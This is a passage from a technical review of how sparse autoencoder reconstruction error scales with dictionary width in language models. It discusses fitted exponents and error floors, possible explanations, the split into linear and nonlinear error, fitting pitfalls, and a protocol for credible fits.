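| **Fitted, GPT-4 at *k* = 32** | | **−0.163** |

The estimates span more than a factor of ten, so it isn't surprising that some cover the measured values. A useful test would measure *a* and *b* independently on the same model whose dictionaries were used to measure the exponent.

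The fit for GPT-2 small is evidence against a pathological regime with *b* = 0.05, since the error falls much faster than that, but it doesn't rule out a milder version. An exponent of −0.26 could mean that *a* is 0.26 and *b* is larger, in which case an autoencoder ten times as wide recovers ten times as many features. It could also mean that *b* is 0.26 and *a* is, say, 0.5, in which case the wider autoencoder recovers only about seven times as many. The error curve is the same in both cases because its exponent depends only on the smaller of the two numbers.

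The fitted exponent also depends on the number of active latents, *k*, which is a more serious problem for any explanation based on frequencies alone. For GPT-4, it changes from −0.163 at *k* = 32 to −0.279 at *k* = 512, although the subject model, the layer and the features are the same. A theory in which the exponent is −*a* can't explain this change. A theory that includes manifolds might, because *b* could change when several latents can be active on the same manifold, but nobody has derived how *b* would change.

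### Explanations that don't rely on frequencies

Brill's original theory treats the data as points on a grid and connects neighbouring points that need the same behaviour from the model. The data breaks up into many clusters if few neighbours are connected, and forms only one large cluster if enough are. At the threshold where this large cluster first appears, the theory gives cluster sizes that correspond to *a* = 1 for high-dimensional data. If features behaved like these clusters, the dictionary exponent would be −1, far steeper than any fitted value.

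Above the threshold, the giant cluster dominates and the exponent no longer depends on feature frequencies. The error then falls as capacity to the power $-c/D$, where *D* is the cluster's dimension and *c* is usually 2 for a piecewise-constant approximation and 4 for a piecewise-linear one.

This regime resembles the geometric theory of Zaher and colleagues, who treat a layer's activations as one curved surface and expect higher-dimensional surfaces to scale less efficiently. A dictionary approximates the surface with flat pieces, one for each set of active latents, so *c* = 4 is a reasonable guess. Zaher and colleagues estimated intrinsic dimensions of about 15 to 26 at six Gemma layers, which gives predicted exponents of −0.27 to −0.15. Those are close to the −0.23 to −0.12 they fitted without a floor in the smaller model. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the same layers had exponents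 of around −0.4 once the fit included a floor, and Brill's capacity isn't the same as a number of latents.

The two theories differ on what a wider dictionary adds. If frequencies set the exponent, extra latents capture rarer features, and removing common features from the data should change the level of the curve more than its slope. If a single surface sets the exponent, extra latents divide that surface into smaller pieces. The stitching experiments on GPT-2 small found both latents that add new information and latents that are finer versions of old ones, so neither theory is likely to be complete.

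Some of the slope may not depend on recurring features or a low-dimensional surface, since reconstruction error also falls slightly with width on random Gaussian vectors, which have neither.

Superposition is another possible explanation for power laws, but in the subject model's own loss rather than the autoencoder's. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) found that when a model packs all its features into too few dimensions, interference makes the loss fall roughly in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions, largely regardless of how often features occur. If language models scale this way, their exponents are weak evidence of how common their features are, which undermines the use of 0.07 to 0.34 as an estimate of *a*.

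## Does the fitted floor mean that some variance can never be explained?

No, because a wide enough dictionary can reconstruct any activation. The floor in a fitted law only describes the widths researchers have tried, and over those widths, an error that falls very slowly looks almost the same as one that doesn't fall at all. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) gives better evidence that some of the error is hard to remove. At two middle layers of Gemma 2, part of the error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, while the rest shrank. The constant part probably comes more from inaccuracies the dictionaries introduce than from noise in the activations.

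### Why there might be a floor

Language models have an error floor because text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model can't always guess the next token. A sparse autoencoder has no similar limit, because its input is the activation it has to reproduce. Gao and colleagues therefore expected no floor, and they say they don't fully understand why their fits need one.

They hypothesize that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, and that the error on less structured components falls more slowly with width. Pure noise would be the extreme case. Their test on random Gaussian vectors supports the link between structure and slope, with an exponent of −0.04 on vectors of 768 numbers, compared with about −0.26 on GPT-2 small. Using 512 times as many latents removes 80% of the error at −0.26 but only 22% at −0.04, where halving the error would take about 34 million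 times as many latents.

Extra width helps a little even on noise, because a larger set of directions is likely to include a closer match to any given vector. In 768 dimensions, the best match among 131,072 random directions typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.16. With 512 times as many directions, this rises only to about 0.20.

Noise should be even harder to capture in larger models, whose activations have more dimensions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) includes a proof that a TopK code with *k* active latents captures at most a share (*k* log *d*)/*d* of variation that is spread evenly over *d* coordinates. For a fixed *k*, increasing *d* from 768 to 12,288 lowers this bound about elevenfold.

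None of this shows that GPT-4's activations contain noise. It shows that noise would bend the scaling curve if it were there.

### A floor or a slow power law?

With an exponent of −0.04, the error from noise falls very slowly, so it isn't a true floor. In the invented example below, structured features contribute an error of 0.30 at 2,048 latents and noise contributes 0.20. Each contribution then falls with the exponent that Gao and colleagues measured. The last column shows a power law fitted to the first four rows, with a floor of 0.12.

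| Width | Structured part | Noise | Total error | Fitted law with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 16,384 | 0.175 | 0.184 | 0.359 | 0.359 |
| 131,072 | 0.102 | 0.169 | 0.271 | 0.271 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.059 | 0.156 | 0.215 | 0.215 |
| 536,870,912 | 0.012 | 0.121 | 0.133 | 0.144 |

The two curves agree to within 0.001 up to a million latents, although only one has a floor. At half a billion latents they differ by 0.01. The fitted floor doesn't correspond to anything in the data. It is 0.12, while the noise contributes between 0.16 and 0.20 over the fitted range and keeps falling.

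One sign of a slow power law is that the fitted floor drops as wider dictionaries are included in the fit, whereas a true floor would stay the same. In this example, fitting the three widths up to 131,072 gives a floor of 0.13, while fitting the three widths from 131,072 to 8.4 million gives 0.10.

Like noise, feature manifolds could produce such a slow term if wider dictionaries keep using their extra latents to represent them.

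Zaher and colleagues compared several formulas on the Gemma dictionaries, including a power law with a floor and a sum of two power laws. They scored each formula with AIC, a measure that rewards a close fit and penalises every extra adjustable number, and the law with a floor usually won. But a floor is a power law with an exponent of zero, so the sum of two power laws can always fit at least as closely. The extra exponent usually improved the fit too little to outweigh its penalty, but that doesn't show that the exponent is zero.

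### Three floors for one model

The joint law's floors for GPT-4, 0.20 at *k* = 32 and 0.16 at *k* = 512, conflict with the compute law's floor of 0.09. Noise could explain why the joint law's floor is lower at *k* = 512, because 512 active latents can capture more noise than 32 can. But noise is unlikely to explain the compute law's floor as well, unless the dictionaries in that fit used far more active latents.

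A slow power law would explain the direction of the disagreement, because the fitted floor should then drop as the widths increase. The compute law covers dictionaries of up to about 10 million latents, while the joint law's data end before a million. But the gap is much larger than in the invented example, so differences in sparsity or fitting error probably contribute. Treating any of the three numbers as a measurement of a property of GPT-4 would be unwise.

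A floor also depends on which variance is measured. The most extreme case is in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, where dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B left only 0.04% of the total variance unexplained. Nearly all of the total variance lay along a single direction, which the dictionaries reconstructed almost perfectly. They left 33% of the variance in all other directions unexplained. A floor fitted to the total variance would be tiny for this model, however much the dictionaries missed in those other directions. Across the models tested, dictionaries with 64 active latents left 12% to 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained. Scaling the activations before training, as Gao and colleagues did, can substantially reduce the gap between the two measures.

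### Splitting the error in two

A single curve of total error can't show what the error consists of. Engels and colleagues (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2025) examined the error vectors themselves, using 329 public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and about 247,000 activations from ordinary text.

Their method relies on missing features being easier than encoder mistakes to predict linearly from the activation. If a feature has no latent and its direction is orthogonal to everything the dictionary has learned, the error contains the feature at full strength, and projecting the activation onto that direction recovers it exactly. Encoder mistakes depend on which latents cross a threshold or enter the top *k*, so a fixed matrix generally can't predict them from the activation.

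The researchers fitted a matrix *B* that predicts the error $x - \hat{x}$ from the activation *x*. They call *Bx* the linear error and the rest the nonlinear error. As a share of the variance in the activations, the nonlinear error is

$$1 - R^2\left(x,\; \hat{x} + Bx\right)$$

where $R^2$ is the share of variance that the reconstruction and the linear prediction explain together.

The matrix explained between 15% and 72% of the error, depending on the dictionary. It did more than undo shrinkage. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations, but if the matrix had only corrected this, its predicted errors would have pointed in the same direction as the activations, with a cosine similarity near 1 instead of the measured value of around 0.5.

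The matrix explained a smaller share of the error in wider dictionaries. At layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model, this smaller share roughly offset the fall in total error, so the nonlinear error hardly changed at a given sparsity. In a hypothetical example, if the total error falls from 0.30 to 0.20 and the share the matrix explains falls from a half to a quarter, the nonlinear error stays at 0.15. The nonlinear error also stayed mostly constant on individual tokens in a sample of 100.

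This isn't a general law. At the other four layers that Engels and colleagues examined this way, the nonlinear error fell somewhat as the dictionaries grew, though they had fewer dictionaries for those layers. Allowing more active latents also lowered the nonlinear error.

### Predicting the length of the error

The length of the error was easier to predict than its direction. At most layers, a linear formula explained 70% to 95% of the variation between tokens in the error's squared length. Token identity, the length of the activation and the model's loss were much worse predictors, though token identity did better at the first few layers.

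Missing features would produce this result. Suppose two of them are at right angles and have strengths of 2 and 3 whenever they are present. The squared length of the error is then 4, 9 or 13, depending on which are present, and the dot product of the activation with a suitable fixed vector gives the same numbers. Symmetric random noise has no such relation, because a noise vector and its opposite have the same length but opposite effects on any dot product.

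The test measures how the error varies between tokens, so it doesn't show that 70% to 95% of the error consists of missing features. A constant amount of noise on every token wouldn't lower the score. If noise added 10 to the squared length everywhere and missing features added between 0 and 4, the formula could still be nearly perfect even though most of the error was noise. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) similarly treats predictable structure in the error and a fitted asymptote as different properties of a reconstruction.

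Dictionaries of different widths also reconstruct the same tokens poorly. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, multiplying a small dictionary's squared error on each token by a single constant predicted a larger dictionary's errors well, though less well when the widths were far apart. Researchers could use this to predict which tokens will have high error in a wider dictionary before training it.

### What is the nonlinear error made of?

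Engels and colleagues propose that the error has three sources:

- features that have no latent yet
- a dense part of the activation, such as noise, that a few directions can't represent
- errors that the dictionary introduces when it estimates the features it has learned

Noise should mostly appear as linear error that remains at very large widths, because the activation contains the noise and a linear map can recover it, at least where the noise has its own directions. The constant nonlinear error is therefore mainly evidence of errors that the dictionary introduces. Engels and colleagues infer some remaining linear error at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, because the fitted floor for the total error is higher than the nonlinear error. But that estimate depends on fitting a floor, and a slow power law can produce a similar fit.

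To check the method, they used a dictionary's reconstructions as artificial activations, so they knew every feature. They removed latents to imitate narrower dictionaries, and added Gaussian noise to the input or the output. The estimated dense part correlated at 0.98 with the input noise, and the estimated introduced part correlated at 0.90 with the output noise.

The method failed on activations built from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions. Even with no added noise, the share of variance that the reconstruction and the matrix explained together dipped when an intermediate number of features was missing, instead of staying constant. The researchers regard random directions as a poor imitation of real activations, but the failure still points to a weakness in the method. When there are far more features than dimensions, a matrix can't fully separate missing features from learned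 ones, so some of the nonlinear error could be missing features.

Other comparisons suggest that the linear and nonlinear parts of the error differ slightly. The team trained new dictionaries on each part of the error from one dictionary of 16,000 latents. These left 59% of the nonlinear error and 54% of the linear error unexplained, and the latents trained on nonlinear error scored about 5 percentage points lower in a test of automatic descriptions. Since a sparse dictionary could explain 41% of the nonlinear error, much of it probably has structure.

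The nonlinear error also affects the subject model's performance. When the researchers added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, performance recovered roughly in proportion to the size of that part.

They then tried two ways of reducing the nonlinear error. The first, gradient pursuit, replaces the encoder with a search for a good combination of latents for each activation, while keeping the dictionary and the number of active latents the same. This cut the total error by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged, perhaps because it mainly corrected simple mistakes such as shrinkage.

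The other approach used dictionaries trained on earlier parts of the network to predict the error at layer 20. It did better but still explained only 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error. The layer's own reconstruction explained 50%, but this result is partly circular because the nonlinear error is a function of that reconstruction.

### What each explanation predicts

The possible causes of a floor make different predictions:

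| Cause | Wider dictionary, same number of active latents | Better search for latents in the same dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | error falls very slowly | little change |
| Rare features | error keeps falling as rarer features get latents | little change |
| Curved manifolds | error falls slowly | little change unless more latents can be active |
| Encoder limits | error may not fall | error falls, if the dictionary itself is good |
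| Incomplete training | error falls only if training also grows enough | little change |

Rare features explain the linear error well. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) repeated the split on Gemma 2 9B with dictionaries trained only on clinical text. On such text, these dictionaries had smaller errors than the general Gemma Scope dictionaries, and a linear map could predict less of the error that remained, as expected if the general dictionaries lack latents for clinical features. But the remaining error was more purely nonlinear, so learning the missing features did not remove all of it.

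A wider dictionary can't make up for features missing from its training data. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives conditions under which an optimal dictionary can leave a feature in its error. Dictionaries trained on web text violated these conditions on code at every size tested. The clearest violations involved latents for whitespace and formatting, which suggests that the dictionaries lacked structure useful for code.

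The same theory implies that some features can't stay in the error as separate directions. If "labrador" only occurs with "dog", an optimal dictionary with a latent for "dog" has to mix some of the labrador direction into that latent. The error is then an incomplete record of what the dictionary has failed to learn.

The main evidence for curved manifolds is the ordering of the fitted floors in Gemma. A possible remedy is to let the dictionary use groups of latents as units. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested this on artificial activations. Each activation combined four of 256 features, which had up to 16 dimensions each, with 1% noise added. With groups of 16 latents, the method captured a 16-dimensional feature using 1.2 groups on average, close to the ideal of one. But the features were flat, so the test can't show whether groups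 would lower a floor caused by curvature.

Encoder limits are compatible with the gradient pursuit result, in which a better search barely reduced the nonlinear error, because the encoder also affects which dictionary training produces. In the toy example with *x* = (1, 2), the latents with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) could reconstruct the activation exactly with values of 1.67 and 0.67. The simple encoder gives 2.2 and 2.0, because each value also includes the part that the two directions share. Different encoder weights would fix this input but give wrong values for activations that combine other latents. The decoder has to adapt to such mistakes during training.

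The amortisation gap is the accuracy lost by using a fast encoder instead of full sparse coding. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains that the encoder computes its answer in one pass, while full sparse coding solves a new optimisation problem for each input. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) states that the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to find an optimal sparse code for every activation. Klindt and colleagues report that encoders with an extra layer recover the true codes better.

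*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) provides the most useful test, using artificial data where full sparse coding recovers the true codes almost perfectly. Sparse autoencoders levelled off at 0.2 to 0.5 on a correlation score, even where theory guarantees that exact recovery is possible. Replacing their encoder with a full search while keeping their dictionary still left them behind a method that learned its own dictionary by searching, so much of the shortfall came from the dictionary. If the same is true of Gemma, gradient pursuit was applied too late to help, after the dictionary had been learned. A fair test would use the better search throughout training, at several widths.

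Incomplete training can't fully explain GPT-4's floor, because Gao and colleagues trained the dictionaries in the joint law to convergence. It is a more plausible explanation for Gemma, where the widest dictionaries probably had too little training. But a dictionary can converge without being the best possible one. In Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic test with varied feature frequencies, BatchTopK and JumpReLU dictionaries left about 29% of the variance unexplained, even though they had as many latents as there were features.

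Engels and colleagues suggested giving autoencoders a separate channel for the dense part of the activation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tests the simplest version of this, with dictionaries that handle the first principal component separately. With the same width and number of active latents, this change cut the error in the remaining directions by 33.9% on Qwen-2.5-7B, but by only 0.8% to 4.9% on the other models tested.

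## What can go wrong when fitting these scaling laws?

Fits go wrong when something besides width changes along the curve, such as sparsity or the amount of training, or when there are too few widths to determine the fitted parameters. Small errors in the data can then change the fit a lot. In a hypothetical example with three widths and no true floor, measuring an error 5% too high for the widest dictionary produces a fitted floor of 0.21.

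### Drifting sparsity

Losses from ReLU dictionaries are comparable only at the same L1 coefficient λ, because the loss includes a penalty equal to λ times the L1 term. In Anthropic's April 2024 results for the residual stream of a four-layer model, raising λ from 2 to 10 cut the L1 term from 30.4 to 12.5 but roughly doubled the penalty, from 61 to 125.

Holding the sparsity coefficient λ fixed doesn't hold sparsity fixed. When Anthropic halved a dictionary's width and doubled its training, L0 (the average number of active latents) fell by 30%, but the MSE barely changed. The two dictionaries would look about equally good on a plot of error against width, because it doesn't show L0.

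Such a drift can hide the effect of width. According to the GPT-4 joint law, at 131,072 latents and *k* = 128, 30% fewer active latents raise the error by about 6%, while doubling the width lowers it by about 7%.

TopK solves this by fixing *k*, but other designs need interpolation to a common L0. For their ReLU dictionaries, Gao and colleagues tried five sparsity penalties and drew straight lines between neighbouring points on log-log axes to estimate the error at 128 active latents.

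Interpolation adds its own error, which can be large if the points are far apart. Anthropic's three residual-stream dictionaries provide a rough test. A straight log-log line between the dictionaries with 82 and 9 active latents predicts an error of 0.142 at 33 active latents, but the measured error is 0.163. The estimate is 13% too low, which is about as much as two doublings of width would reduce the error in the example above.

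In Zaher and colleagues' leave-one-out check, interpolation explained over 99% of the variation in the held-out errors for the typical layer and width, but less than 95% in 7% of cases for the smaller Gemma model. Interpolation also requires some dictionaries with fewer active latents than the target and some with more. One version of ProLU that Gao and colleagues tested never had more than 25 active latents, even with small penalties, so they could not estimate its error at 128.

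### Unequal training

If wide dictionaries are further from convergence than narrow ones, the fitted curve of error against width is too shallow. In Koriagin and colleagues' dictionaries for one layer of a Llama model, the exponent for unexplained variance between 16,000 and 128,000 latents is −0.10 after 1.28 billion training tokens, but only −0.05 after 128 million.

Gao and colleagues left their unconverged dictionary with 16 million latents out of the main series but plotted its best checkpoint in an appendix.

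The widest Gemma Scope dictionaries probably had too little training. Zaher and colleagues filter out dictionaries whose error rises with width, but this only partly solves the problem, because a badly undertrained dictionary can still have a slightly lower error than a narrower one and pass the filter. Excluding runs whose training curves were still falling would be safer, since that rule doesn't depend on whether a point fits the law.

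A learning rate that suits only some of the widths also distorts the curve. For their ReLU baselines, Gao and colleagues tried four rates, each twice the previous one. The best rate on such a grid can be about 40% away from the true optimum, which matters most if the autoencoder's error is sensitive to the rate at large widths. Repeating the search at one of the largest widths would show whether an extrapolated rate is still close to optimal there.

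Compute-limited fits, unlike fits at convergence, depend on batch size and gradient clipping, so they are specific to a training recipe. Gao and colleagues clipped gradients when training autoencoders on GPT-4 but not on GPT-2 small, so a difference between the two models' compute curves could come partly from the recipe.

Comparisons between designs also depend on how much tuning each one received. In a June 2024 replication, Anthropic found that TopK and Gated dictionaries had much lower errors than standard ones at similar sparsity, although it had put less work into optimising the TopK and Gated ones. Unequal tuning is therefore unlikely to explain TopK's advantage. But Anthropic compared errors at a given sparsity, so it didn't test whether TopK also improves faster with width.

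### Two ways to normalise

Gao and colleagues divide the squared error by the error of always predicting the mean activation, while Zaher and colleagues divide it by the activation's squared length. Suppose the mean activation has length 3, and activations lie at an average squared distance of 1 from it. Predicting the mean then gives a squared error of 1, and the average squared length is 9 + 1 = 10. A dictionary with a squared error of 0.30 has a normalised error of 0.30 by the first method and 0.03 by the second.

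In this example, the choice multiplies every error by the same factor. This rescales the curve and its floor, but doesn't change the exponent or the floor's share of the total error.

The exponent can also change with how researchers average the error. Suppose a sample has 99 ordinary tokens whose activations have a squared length of 1, and one first token whose activation has a squared length of 100. The mean activation is close to zero. A narrow dictionary has a squared error of 0.30 on each ordinary token, and a dictionary eight times as wide has a squared error of 0.15. Both have a squared error of 5 on the first token.

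| Method | Narrow | Eight times as wide | Log-log slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total error divided by total squared length | 0.174 | 0.100 | −0.27 |
| Average of each token's own ratio | 0.298 | 0.149 | −0.33 |

In the first row, the constant error on the long token acts like a floor of 0.025. In the second row it almost disappears, because that token counts no more than any other. The GPT-4 law avoids this problem because Gao and colleagues scaled every activation to the same length first.

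Averaging the ratios lets a few extreme tokens dominate the result, so Zaher and colleagues dropped the highest and lowest 5% of the ratios for each dictionary. They also repeated the analysis with cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between an activation and its reconstruction, and their main regression scores changed by at most 0.03. But trimming may discard the tokens that contain features the dictionary lacks, since those tokens may have the highest errors.

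### Leaving out the floor

A fit without a floor measures the slope of the total error. With *R* for the reducible error and *B* for the floor, that slope at a given width is

$$\beta_{\text{apparent}} = \beta\,\frac{R}{R+B}$$

With *R* = 0.22, *B* = 0.20 and β = −0.163, this gives the slope of −0.085 already mentioned for GPT-4 at *k* = 32 and 131,072 latents. For a line drawn between two widths *n*₁ and *n*₂, Zaher and colleagues derive the corresponding formula:

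$$\beta_{\text{apparent}} = \beta + \frac{1}{\log(n_2/n_1)}\,\log\frac{1+B/R_2}{1+B/R_1}$$

The added term is positive because *R*₂ is smaller than *R*₁. Across three layers of Gemma 2 2B, it ranges from 0.15 at the least curved layer to 0.28 at the most curved.

A missing floor makes the reducible error seem to fall too slowly, but it makes long-range predictions of the total too optimistic. Extending the −0.085 line from 131,072 latents gives an error of 0.20 at about 800 million latents. The law with the floor gives 0.25 there and never quite reaches 0.20. (A term that falls very slowly would give similar results to a floor over the fitted range.)

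Researchers with only two widths can't estimate a floor, but they can report the slope between the two and state which widths they used. This loses very little, since at nearly every Gemma layer the two-point slope was within 0.01 of the exponent from Zaher and colleagues' four-coefficient fit. To compare this slope with a law that has a floor, they need to compute the slope of that law's total error over the same widths.

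### Too few widths

At a fixed sparsity, a power law with a floor has three unknowns: the level, the exponent and the floor. Measurements at three widths determine them exactly, leaving no data to test the fit. The next table shows how fragile such a fit is. The true errors follow a pure power law with an exponent of −0.10, falling from 0.50 at 10,000 latents to 0.315 at a million.

| Measurement error | Fitted exponent | Fitted floor | Predicted error at 100 million latents |
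|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.10 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Narrowest dictionary 10% too high | −0.27 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Widest dictionary 5% too high | −0.19 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

The second row resembles Gao and colleagues' compute-limited series, where the smallest dictionaries didn't follow the trend. Including them in the fit can bend the curve and create a floor, while excluding them means deciding where the trend starts. Slightly too little training would produce the third row.

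Joint fits over width and sparsity can look better supported than they are. Zaher and colleagues fit six coefficients at each of the six Gemma layers with enough widths to fit a floor. Before filtering, they had 212 combinations of layer, width and sparsity, or about 35 per fit. But each layer had at most seven widths, and they interpolated the results at each width to nine sparsities. If the dictionaries at one width had too little training, all nine of its points would probably be too high, and adding more sparsities wouldn't reveal the mistake.

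Such fits also have several local optima, so the result can depend on where the search starts. Zaher and colleagues ran the search from eight different sets of starting coefficients and kept the best fit.

Training dictionaries at more widths is the obvious remedy, but it takes a lot of compute. A check that takes less is to refit the law without the narrowest dictionary and then without the widest. If the floor moves a lot, the data doesn't determine it. Predicting the widest dictionary's error from the others is a stronger test, because a flexible formula can't be adjusted to match a point left out of the fit.

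### Is a lower error at greater width an improvement?

Each active latent in a wider dictionary carries more information, so part of the fall in error comes from a looser information bottleneck. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose counting the bits needed to describe an activation. If each active latent's value takes *b* bits, the description length is at most about

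$$\mathrm{DL} = L_0\,(b + \log_2 n)$$

where log₂ *n* is the number of bits needed to identify one latent among *n*. The full description also includes the decoder, but its length is spread over all the activations, so it matters little for a large dataset.

This allows a fairer comparison for GPT-4. With 7 bits per value, 32 active latents out of 131,072 take 768 bits, and 32 out of about a million take 864. The narrower dictionary could use 36 active latents for the same 864 bits. By the joint law, that would lower its error from 0.419 to 0.411, compared with 0.356 for the wider dictionary. The looser bottleneck therefore accounts for only about an eighth of the improvement, so the unfairness that Gao and colleagues warn about is fairly small at these widths.

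Ayonrinde and colleagues compare three descriptions of a GPT-2 activation. A public dictionary with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, takes 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 numbers at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits. They give 13,993 bits for a lookup table with one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, but this seems to be a mistake, because they multiply the two terms in the formula's brackets instead of adding them. Adding them gives about 2,006 bits. The dictionary still has the shortest description, though by a much smaller margin, and it is the only one of the three that loses information, explaining 93% of the variance.

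A proper comparison holds reconstruction error constant. Ayonrinde and colleagues compared dictionaries with the same test MSE on images of handwritten digits. The latents looked like whole digits in wide dictionaries with few active latents, and like small fragments in narrow dictionaries with many. A dictionary between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its latents looked like pen strokes.

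Description length can also limit unnecessary feature splitting. Suppose two features are each present on 10% of tokens. A dictionary can have one latent for each, or add a third for the combination, in which case only one latent is ever active. The table counts the bits needed to say which latents are active:

| Tokens with both features | Average active, two latents | Average active, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
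|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8% (strongly related) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The third latent always makes the code sparser, but it only shortens the description when the features often occur together.

In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) used the same approach for dictionaries with grouped latents. Reconstruction alone favours making the groups as large as possible, so they chose the group size by description length. On DINOv3, a vision model, grouped dictionaries described activations more compactly than ordinary ones, and the concepts they recovered typically had two to four dimensions.

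A short description doesn't guarantee meaningful latents, so someone still has to inspect them. In the June 2024 replication, Anthropic staff rated 100 latents without knowing which dictionary each came from. They found no discernible difference between designs, despite large differences in error. Anthropic points out that removing shrinkage can lower the MSE without changing the directions a dictionary has learned. Earlier, the team had dropped a tanh sparsity penalty that improved the trade-off between error and sparsity but made latents harder to interpret.

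### A protocol for a credible fit

1. Fix *k*, or train dictionaries with sparsities on both sides of the target at every width and test the interpolation on dictionaries left out of it.
2. Use the same convergence rule at every width, repeat the learning-rate search near the top of the range, and exclude unfinished runs before looking at the fit.
3. Report the layer, the sparsity, the share of dead latents, the baseline error and the method of averaging over tokens.
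4. Train at least five widths that span a factor of 100 or more. Three determine a curve with a floor, and the others can test it.
5. Fit the law with and without a floor, then refit it without the narrowest and the widest dictionary, and publish all the results.
6. Predict the error of the widest dictionary from the others, and mark any prediction beyond it as an extrapolation.
7. Compare widths at equal description length as well as equal *k*, and have people rate a sample of latents without knowing the width.
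8. Publish the individual errors, so that others can try a different formula.
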